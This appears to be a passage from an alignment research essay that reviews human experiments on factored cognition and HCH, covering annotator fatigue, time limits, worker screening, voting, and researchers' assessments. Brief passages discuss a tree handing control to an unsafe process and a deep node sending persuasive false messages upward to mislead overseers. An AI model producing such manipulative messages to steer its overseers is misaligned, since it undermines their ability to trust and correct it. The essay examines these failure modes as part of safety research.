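Two of the students also gave longer runs of the same label over time, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as working on autopilot. Longer tweets did not produce noticeably more disagreement, so harder material is an unlikely explanation for the decline in agreement. But the later batches coincided with tests and exam preparation, and the students spread the work over more days. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 when the labels were more than a day apart. The software hid the students' labels from one another, but students who labelled the same tweet within a minute may have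 been sitting together, so some of the early agreement could have come from talking.

People also disagree with themselves. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators each unknowingly labelled 80 items a second time and gave the same label to 61 and 67 of them. One annotator called 5.6% of recent items "annoying" in one batch and 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day. The rate showed no trend within either batch, so the difference looks like a change of mood or standards between days rather than tiredness.

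The order of the work also affects people's judgments. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment in which annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first, and in 41.3% when it shared a screen with a question about offensive language. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* reports that judgments also depend on the order of the items. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) give fatigue as one possible reason and the influence of the previous item, which may pull the next judgment towards it or push it away, as another. They advise giving each annotator the items in random order.

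In a tree, nobody can combine the answers to subquestions until other people have written them. If a group works through one tree in a single session, its members do the final and most important step when they are most tired. Running several trees at once, each at a different stage, would spread the tiredness more evenly across the steps.

### Nine million annotations with little decline

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, expected to find a large decline among Mechanical Turk workers and did not. They examined about nine million annotations that workers had made over three to nine months. These are the averages for workers who completed at least 100 tasks:

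| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of an image | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about images | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking other workers' answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The busiest 1% of describers worked an estimated 45 eight-hour days each. Workers who checked answers became about 25% faster. The clearest sign of boredom was that the descriptions became slightly more repetitive. About 7% of describers eventually reused generic sentences that fitted almost any picture. In a decomposition tree, such answers would be accurate but useless to the person who asked.

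These workers could stop whenever they felt tired, while Robison's students had to finish the session. Hata and colleagues also tracked accuracy over each worker's whole time on a task, so averaging could hide a dip at the end of every evening. The images varied, and workers had to respond to every one.

Selection also affects the results. Only 657 of the 2,674 describers did enough tasks to be included. In a separate experiment with 1,134 workers, Hata and colleagues required either 96% or 70% accuracy for payment. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% under both rules. But of the 267 workers who faced the 96% requirement and could see their scores, 200 stopped once they fell below it instead of improving.

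Pay may help tired people keep trying. Luna and colleagues cite a study in which an unexpected cash reward partly restored attention after an hour, and another in which the threat of losing a large sum made attention decline less. Hata's experiment suggests that payment rules do less to raise a worker's normal accuracy.

Ought's Mosaic sessions were short and the work was varied, so tiredness is unlikely to explain why the group solved so few exam questions. The 90-second limit is a better explanation.

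### Small pieces with and without a clock

A rested person can still do badly if she has to rush. Ought's participants worked frantically under the 90-second limit, which might suggest that very small pieces of work are stressful in themselves. Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015), in *Break It Down*, tested small pieces without a deadline. Each of 110 people did one kind of task both whole and in pieces:

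| Task | Whole | In pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Add up ten prices on a receipt | Add one price at a time to a running total |
| Sorting | Put seven lines in order by how many odd numbers each contains | Compare two lines at a time |
| Transcription | Type out 30 seconds of speech | Type out five short clips |

People made fewer mistakes on all three tasks when the tasks were split into pieces. For the receipts, the statistical model's estimate is that about 10% of totals were wrong when the task was done whole and 5% when it was split. Splitting made arithmetic and sorting slower but had little effect on the speed of transcription, perhaps because people already paused the recording to type it in parts. The extra time per receipt was about 42 seconds according to the paper's text, but 19 seconds according to the model. On average, 77% of participants preferred the split tasks.

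Cheng and colleagues also interrupted some of the tasks eight times with a short arithmetic problem that took about seven seconds. The interruptions slowed people who were adding up a whole receipt but made little difference to the split tasks, and they did not noticeably increase errors in either. However, the evidence that splitting protects against interruptions is weak, and it is hard to apply to a participant who waits days or weeks for the answer to her subquestion.

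Short pieces of work don't have to be rushed. Each piece of the receipt task took only seven to ten seconds, far less than Ought's 90, but workers had only a price and a running total to read. A participant in Mosaic had to understand a question, read any answers and decide what to do next. At 200 words a minute, three answers of 400 characters take a minute to read, which leaves her 30 of her 90 seconds to think.

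Switching between kinds of work may add to time pressure. In *Chain Reactions*, Cai, Iqbal and Teevan (2016) found that people did simple writing tasks faster after another task of the same type. A scheduler could give each participant several similar nodes from different trees in a row.

The experiment by Cheng and colleagues gives decomposition only limited support. The researchers had already worked out how to split the task, and the same person did every piece, so nobody had to explain anything to a stranger.

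An experimenter could separate the effects of haste and tiredness by randomly assigning people to work at the start or end of a session, with or without a time limit. Suppose rested people get 90% of nodes right without a limit and 70% with one, while tired people get 84% and 55%. The limit lowers rested people's accuracy by 20 points, and tiredness lowers accuracy by six points when there is no limit. Together they lower it by 35 points, more than the sum of 26, because the limit lowers tired people's accuracy by 29 points instead of 20.

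### How few workers pass a strict test

Crowd workers vary in ability at least as much as Relay's programmers did. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, looked for Mechanical Turk workers who could reliably judge summaries of articles. They admitted only people with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%, then tested 200 of them:

| Stage | Workers left |
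|---|---|
| Started the test | 200 |
| Passed a check that they were reading the instructions | 138 |
| Made at most one mistake in judging the summaries | 26 |
| Completed about an hour of further judging | 12 |

The 12 who finished were 6% of the original group and cost about $43 each to find. Not all the others lacked skill, since seven of the 26 never started the last stage. Finishing didn't guarantee care either, as one of the 12 submitted most of the work in less time than it would take to read the articles.

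Amazon's approval statistics are a poor substitute for such a test. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) compared workers with different records on two language tasks. Those with approval rates below 99% did badly on both. Among the rest, more experienced workers did better at marking every mention of two people or things in a document, but the least and most experienced did better than those in between at rating the sentiment of short texts. In a follow-up, 60 of 92 workers who met the usual qualification of at least 1,000 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate did well at marking mentions. The qualification therefore excludes many poor workers but still admits many others. The sentiment task also attracted poor work even though it paid some workers more than $40 an hour.

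A sample of the actual work is more useful. Hata and colleagues used a worker's first five tasks to predict her accuracy on the last tenth, with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points when assuming that everyone was average. To estimate accuracy in a tree, the experimenter could give each recruit five nodes with known answers, taken from unrelated trees.

### What a vote can correct

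Ensembling works when people make different mistakes. If each person is right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority of three people is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. If each person is right 84% of the time, the majority is right 93% of the time.

Now suppose that one node in ten misleads most people. Each person has a 30% chance of getting such a node right and a 90% chance on any other node. Average accuracy is still 84%, but voting helps much less:

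| People at each node | Errors independent | One node in ten misleads most people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 84% |
| 3 | 93% | 90% |
| 9 | 99% | 91% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 90% |

With enough voters, the group gets every node right except the misleading ones, all of which it gets wrong. For example, one of Ought's film reviews included a quotation that made adult activists sound like teenagers. That quotation would mislead a large group as easily as a small one.

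Agreement among workers can hide this problem. When Hata and colleagues had three new workers repeat 15,000 majority decisions six months later, the results matched 99.3% of the time, which shows that the votes were stable but not that they were correct. Their own check of 1,000 decisions is better evidence of accuracy, and it agreed with the majority 98.2% of the time. But judging whether a phrase fits a picture is easy. On the harder task of judging summaries, Zhang's selected workers agreed well with one another but matched experts less closely than expected. Three experts who did the same hour of judging agreed with one another even less than the workers did, so it isn't clear who was right. On questions such as whether a remark is offensive, Eckman and colleagues warn against treating the majority's view as the truth.

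A vote can also produce an answer that no single person would reach. Suppose an argument is sound only if all three of its steps are. Ann rejects only the first step, Ben only the second and Cara only the third. If they vote on each step, every step passes two to one, so the group accepts the argument. An HCH made of copies of any one of them would reject it.

Voting among copies of one person would mainly remove that person's random slips. The annotator who kept 61 of 80 labels gives a rough idea of how common these slips are. If there were only two labels and all items were equally difficult, this annotator would give their usual label about 86% of the time. The majority of three copies would give that label about 95% of the time, whether or not it was correct.

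### When screening reverses the bias

Because tiredness, haste and weak skills mostly lower a group's score, its failures are weaker evidence about HCH than its successes. Screening can reverse this if Hugh is an ordinary hired worker, because a tree of the best 6% of applicants has an advantage over his HCH. Its successes may depend on the participants' ability, while its failures are evidence that his HCH would fail too. If Hugh is a carefully chosen expert, the same screening only brings the participants closer to his ability. An experimenter should decide how able Hugh is before choosing a pass mark. Letting tired people leave can have a similar effect to screening, since the weakest workers may leave first.

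A strict test also selects people who share the views of whoever wrote the answer key. Zhang's workers had to match the researchers' own ratings, so a tree of such workers might share the researchers' blind spots.

Screening also leaves a small pool. Zhang's 12 workers could not fill a 13-node tree without someone doing two nodes. At the same pass rate, finding 13 people would mean testing about 217 and spending roughly $560 for a single tree. If the same 13 people then worked on another tree, they would start with no memories of that tree, but they would bring practice and shared habits from the first.

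## What researchers have concluded about HCH from human runs

Ought's experimenters drew few conclusions about HCH from their results. Other researchers went further, but they argued mostly from working life, introspection or imagining copies of themselves, and treated the human runs as supporting evidence.

### The experimenters' caution

In Ought's *Progress update* (2018), Andreas Stuhlmüller hesitantly judged factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". This verdict is relative to his expectations, which he didn't state, so a reader can infer only that the sessions hadn't changed his mind much. In later comments, he added that it would have been a mistake to stop refining the design at any point and scale it up.

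He also admitted to "a bit of a sleight of hand" in his talk on factored cognition, because his examples split up concrete problems, such as rough numerical estimates. For problems far beyond the abilities of the person in charge, people would have to write general procedures for learning and for reasoning with concepts, which he thought would be harder to get right. The SAT sessions tested only the splitting of concrete problems, so a group that can work out a narrator's attitude from her word choice may still be unable to split up a subject that none of its members understands.

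Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving math problems by relay* says the results don't really show that Relay is much less efficient than working alone, because players might improve with practice. When a reader asked what the experiment had taught him about factored cognition, Goldhaber said there wasn't much to conclude. The groups had found the puzzles hard, but he couldn't tell whether this was because of the choice of puzzles, the teams or the software. If the puzzles had been easy, Ought might have gone on to hold competitions between teams. Success could therefore have encouraged supporters of HCH, but Relay's failures had too many possible explanations to discourage them much.

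### A hired worker, a table or a manual

William Saunders, who led the film-review experiment, argued in 2019 that people who imagine ordinary hired workers in the tree can misunderstand why HCH might be safe. He described three versions of HCH.

In the version Saunders calls Mechanical Turk, a worker named Bob receives a question, thinks for a short time, asks other workers subquestions and combines their answers. The argument for safety is that Bob means well, thinks in human concepts and writes in plain language that others can monitor. Saunders didn't think this was enough, because a large tree of well-meaning Bobs might still hand over control, deliberately or by accident, to an unsafe process.

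The lookup-table version replaces Bob with a table of 100 million possible questions, written by a team of safety researchers led by Alice. For each question, the team also writes the subquestions to ask and simple code for combining the answers. At ten minutes per entry, this would take one person about 8,300 working years.

In the overseer's-manual version, Alice's team writes instructions for splitting questions, tests them on people like Bob and monitors how well he follows them. Saunders compares Bob to a trained translator, who can translate any ten-word English sentence into German even though nobody could list all the translations. Similarly, Bob is in effect a compressed copy of a table too big to write out.

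One commenter objected that this gives up part of HCH's appeal. Some people had liked Christiano's approach because researchers wouldn't have to find and solve every critical problem of reasoning before building the system. With a table or a manual, they seem to have to. Saunders agreed "to some extent". He noted that Bob can still correct some things the manual's writers missed, such as a typo in a question, though he can notice little when messages are very short. Alice's team could also add entries to the table, including a thousand questions that check whether something has gone wrong.

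Vaniver (2019) likewise thought that keeping HCH both general and safe would depend heavily on the manual, and saw no satisfying way to improve the method it teaches. It is much harder to find out which style of thinking best estimates how many golf balls fit in a Boeing 737 than to find out the number itself. If Hugh uses his own style of thinking to judge that style, he may not notice its flaws. Experimenters could compare two manuals by giving them to different groups and scoring the groups' answers, but only on questions whose answers the experimenters already know.

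If Saunders is right, most human runs tested the wrong version of HCH, because crowd workers and Relay's players had no manual to follow. The strategies document of Ought's Mosaic group was closer to a manual, but it kept growing and participants didn't follow it consistently.

In a proper test, Alice's team would finish the manual before the first tree, train everyone on it and leave it unchanged until the last tree was done. Conventions from the manual would then be part of the design, but those that participants picked up from each other would still be a departure, because the team would not have examined them. If the team revised the manual halfway through, people at the later nodes would follow a different function π from people at the earlier ones, and the score would not apply to either version alone.

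### Wentworth and the infinite bureaucracy

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, reached a much harsher conclusion in what he called an uncharitable rant, published in 2022. He warned that it gave his intuitions, not his considered view. He described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy and argued that anyone who has done intellectual work at a company with more than a dozen people knows that humans are bad at splitting it up. He thought filling the tree with helpful copies wouldn't solve the problem, because most bureaucrats are already decent people trying to help. In his view, organisations lack good coordination and clean ways to connect one group's work to another's.

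Wentworth thought Relay had confirmed this. A participant had told him that the shared document was mostly useless and that people kept repeating each other's work. Eventually one player, supposedly the same one in most cases, would ignore the document and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. Wentworth said this basically matched the official account. The published account does describe long, messy documents, but it also describes three players quickly building on each other's work to solve Prize Strings. If the participant's story is accurate, some of Relay's four solutions are not evidence for decomposition, because a strong player solved the puzzle without using the others' work. The story doesn't make the failures stronger evidence about groups that have practised.

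Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had expected Relay to go badly but was still more hopeful than Wentworth. Before anyone had played, he guessed that one of the puzzles would take more than 250 hours, or 1,500 ten-minute turns, unless one person could solve it in a single turn. He later said he would have been significantly more optimistic if players had 30 minutes each. Because he had predicted the result, it gave him little reason to change his mind.

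Shah's best reply to Wentworth was that an elaborate procedure takes less time to teach to an HCH than to a company's staff, because only one Hugh has to learn it before he is copied. If the procedure takes 100 hours to learn, training 13 people takes 1,300 hours, while training an HCH of any size takes 100. Shah suspected that Relay's players could have done significantly better with a protocol designed in advance. Wentworth accepted the argument about training time and added that if so much depends on preparation, testing it on people should be a high priority. He credited Ought with having done some of that work.

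Goldhaber's experience also suggests that preparation matters. As a Relay player, he at first pushed each puzzle as far as possible and left haphazard notes. Over time the players developed a shorthand and shared strategies, and he learned to decide what result a piece of work should return before deciding how to do it. A manual could teach new players this rule on their first day.

Wei Dai, who was sceptical of HCH for other reasons, questioned whether evidence from companies applies to it. He argued that economic theories of why organisations are inefficient depend on people having different interests, whereas copies of Hugh all want the same thing. HCH also has unlimited labour available for coordination, he said. Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups where about 20 people mostly shared a goal and still had plenty of coordination problems.

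Another commenter supported Wentworth with an example from a shared house. Early in the pandemic, the residents often spent hours each week negotiating rules. They trusted each other completely, but they found it hard to weigh an outing's value to one person against the risk to the others until they agreed that everyone could do as they liked but would pay the house $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus.

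Copies of Hugh would share goals, so they wouldn't need to bargain, and they would understand each other's preferences better than housemates do. But they wouldn't know what another copy had just read. A commenter who had worked on hardware teams described how serious this lack of context can be. Changing an algorithm was sometimes the best way to fix a problem with a laser, but only someone who knew about both would think of it. The comparison with companies therefore applies better to missing context than to office politics.

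Wentworth also worried that someone deep in the tree might ignore the question and send back an urgent, persuasive message for the person at the top. People might pass it upward because it is persuasive, whether or not it is true, and a bigger tree would produce more of these messages to compete with each other. No human run could have tested this. If one node in ten million produced such a message, Christiano's ten-level tree of 1.1 billion nodes would contain about 110 of them, while Ought's tree of 195 assignments would have had about one chance in 51,000 of containing any. Experimenters could plant a message in a small tree to see how far it travels, but this wouldn't show how often people would write one.

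### Harth's limit on asking and solving

Rafael Harth's objection depends much less on experiments. He compares a person who has one hour at the top of an HCH tree with a person who thinks about the same problem for a hundred years. Both split problems up. Even to multiply 12 by 17 in your head, you might work out 10 × 17 and 2 × 17 separately. But the long-lived thinker can switch between asking and solving millions of times and use each answer to choose a better question, while the person in the tree has time for only a few rounds.

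Harth models this by supposing that each answer increases a person's understanding by a fraction c of what she already has. If she starts at 1, then after t questions she has reached

f(t) = (1 + c)ᵗ.

Let c be 0.5 for the person in the tree. After ten questions, her understanding reaches about 58. The long-lived thinker has to answer her own questions quickly, so suppose she gains only a thousandth as much from each. At one question a minute for eight hours a day, she passes 58 after 17 days (about 8,100 questions) and reaches about 22,000 after six weeks (20,000 questions). If solving the problem requires an understanding of 100, the person in the tree can't solve it in ten questions, even if her copies answer every one perfectly.

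A person in an HCH tree could ask a copy of herself what to ask next. Harth doubts that this would help, because a good question depends on the answers so far, and finding the perfect one should be roughly as hard as solving the whole problem. The person would also have to put everything she had learned into words to get useful advice. When a thousand hours of work lower in the tree come back to her as a short answer, she doesn't gain the understanding behind it. Vaniver gives the related example of someone designing a car, who revises each part after learning what the other parts need. This is difficult if the people working on different parts can't talk to each other.

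These are limits of HCH itself. Better human experiments would not remove Harth's objection, because even rested, isolated participants of identical skill would each have only a few rounds. Giving participants more time would raise the limit, but a hard enough problem would still exceed it.

Supporters can reply that one copy can pass her notes to another, who then has ten questions of her own. If a fraction k of the understanding survives each handover, each copy multiplies it by

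k(1 + c)¹⁰.

When c is 0.5, understanding keeps growing as long as more than 1.7% of it survives, but at least 61% has to survive when c is 0.05. The disagreement therefore depends on how much a person learns from each answer and how much of that she can write down. Nobody has measured either number for people working on hard problems. Relay experiments could help estimate k, as Liu's did for AI agents by comparing short notes with full records.

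Harth also predicted, with 85% confidence, that Ought would not demonstrate anything like solving the hardest exercise in a textbook using a tree that resembled strong HCH, with people who were new to the material and had at most 30 minutes each. Before working through his argument, he would have said 50% to 60%. By then Ought had ended its factored evaluation experiments and was turning to other work, so the prediction could come true without anyone attempting the exercise.

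Even a failed attempt would have given supporters little reason to change their minds. In a discussion of the textbook test, one commenter didn't expect a small number of people to pass it without additional tricks, and doubted that Ought had expected this either. Ought had long planned to make trees larger by automating or reusing people's work. If a supporter of HCH gives a small group a 5% chance of solving the exercise and a sceptic gives it 1%, failure would favour the sceptic's view by a factor of only 1.04, while success would favour the supporter's by a factor of five.

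Harth was more hopeful about debate, in which the AI systems supply the decomposition and the judge only has to check it. Ought's film-review judges also received arguments that someone else had split up, so their results are more relevant to debate than to the part of HCH that Harth considers hardest.

### A day at every node

The most optimistic estimate is Christiano's guess that a tree ten levels deep, in which each person has a day and can ask ten subquestions, could get from no calculus to general relativity. He didn't explain how the tree would do this, and he didn't reply when cousin_it, the commenter who had prompted the guess, asked him to describe a typical day for people at different levels.

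Human runs have not come close to testing Christiano's guess. If a day means eight hours of work, each person in his tree has 320 times as long as a Mosaic participant with a 90-second limit, and 48 times as long as a Relay player. Relay's failures are therefore weak evidence against his guess, but better evidence against Ought's hope that very short contributions would be enough.

At the $25 an hour that Ought offered its contractors, a full ten-level tree would cost about $222 billion. A three-level tree would need 111 people for a day each and cost about $22,000. The group could attempt a textbook exercise in a subject that takes one person a month to learn. Because each person would have a full day, ten-minute turns could not explain a failure. The difficulty would be the time spent waiting for answers, which does not count against Hugh's time in HCH. If everyone asked their ten questions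 one at a time, using each answer to choose the next question, the person at the top would do one day's work spread over 111 days.

Christiano was also less confident about the AI systems meant to approximate HCH than about the ideal tree. He thought a version built from an AI's predictions of a person would probably be less capable than the AI making the predictions. He also expected that a more guarded person would make the system safer but less capable.

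Wentworth says that in 2019 he asked Christiano what he would do when Ought's experiments failed, and that Christiano said he would go back to more foundational research. Christiano had done so by 2022. But this is Wentworth's account, and it doesn't establish that Christiano went back because of the human runs.

### From participants to language models

Ought began trying language models while its human experiments were still running. By October 2019 it was exploring whether they could automate decomposition, and *Progress update October 2019* (2019) reports that they reached 30% accuracy on Complex Web Questions, a set of questions that each require several facts. After Ought announced the film-review results in a post on *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, a reader asked whether this was the final update on the experiments, since the results didn't seem very conclusive.

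By August 2022 Elicit had become an AI research assistant, and Ought described it in an AMA, an online question-and-answer session, as an implementation of factored cognition. In one example from the AMA, the initial question is whether a study was double-blind. Software breaks this down into smaller questions until a language model only checks whether a particular paragraph says there was a placebo. The model returns a confidence level and the most relevant phrases. Stuhlmüller called this the "natural continuation" of the work with human participants, and said that building a real product had helped narrow the gap between research assumptions and actual use.

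The purpose of the research had also changed. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a later introduction for programmers, presents decomposition as a way to make language models' reasoning explicit and therefore easier for people to supervise. Programs called recipes specify how to break down a task, much as Alice's table does in Saunders's example.

Language models meet several of HCH's assumptions better than any group of volunteers, but their successes and failures don't show what a person would have done with the same context. Ought changed direction before testing whether people trained on a fixed manual can break down a subject they don't understand, whether spending a day at each node would make up for what they lose in handovers, and whether Mosaic's regular participants would have done as well without their memories of the tree.
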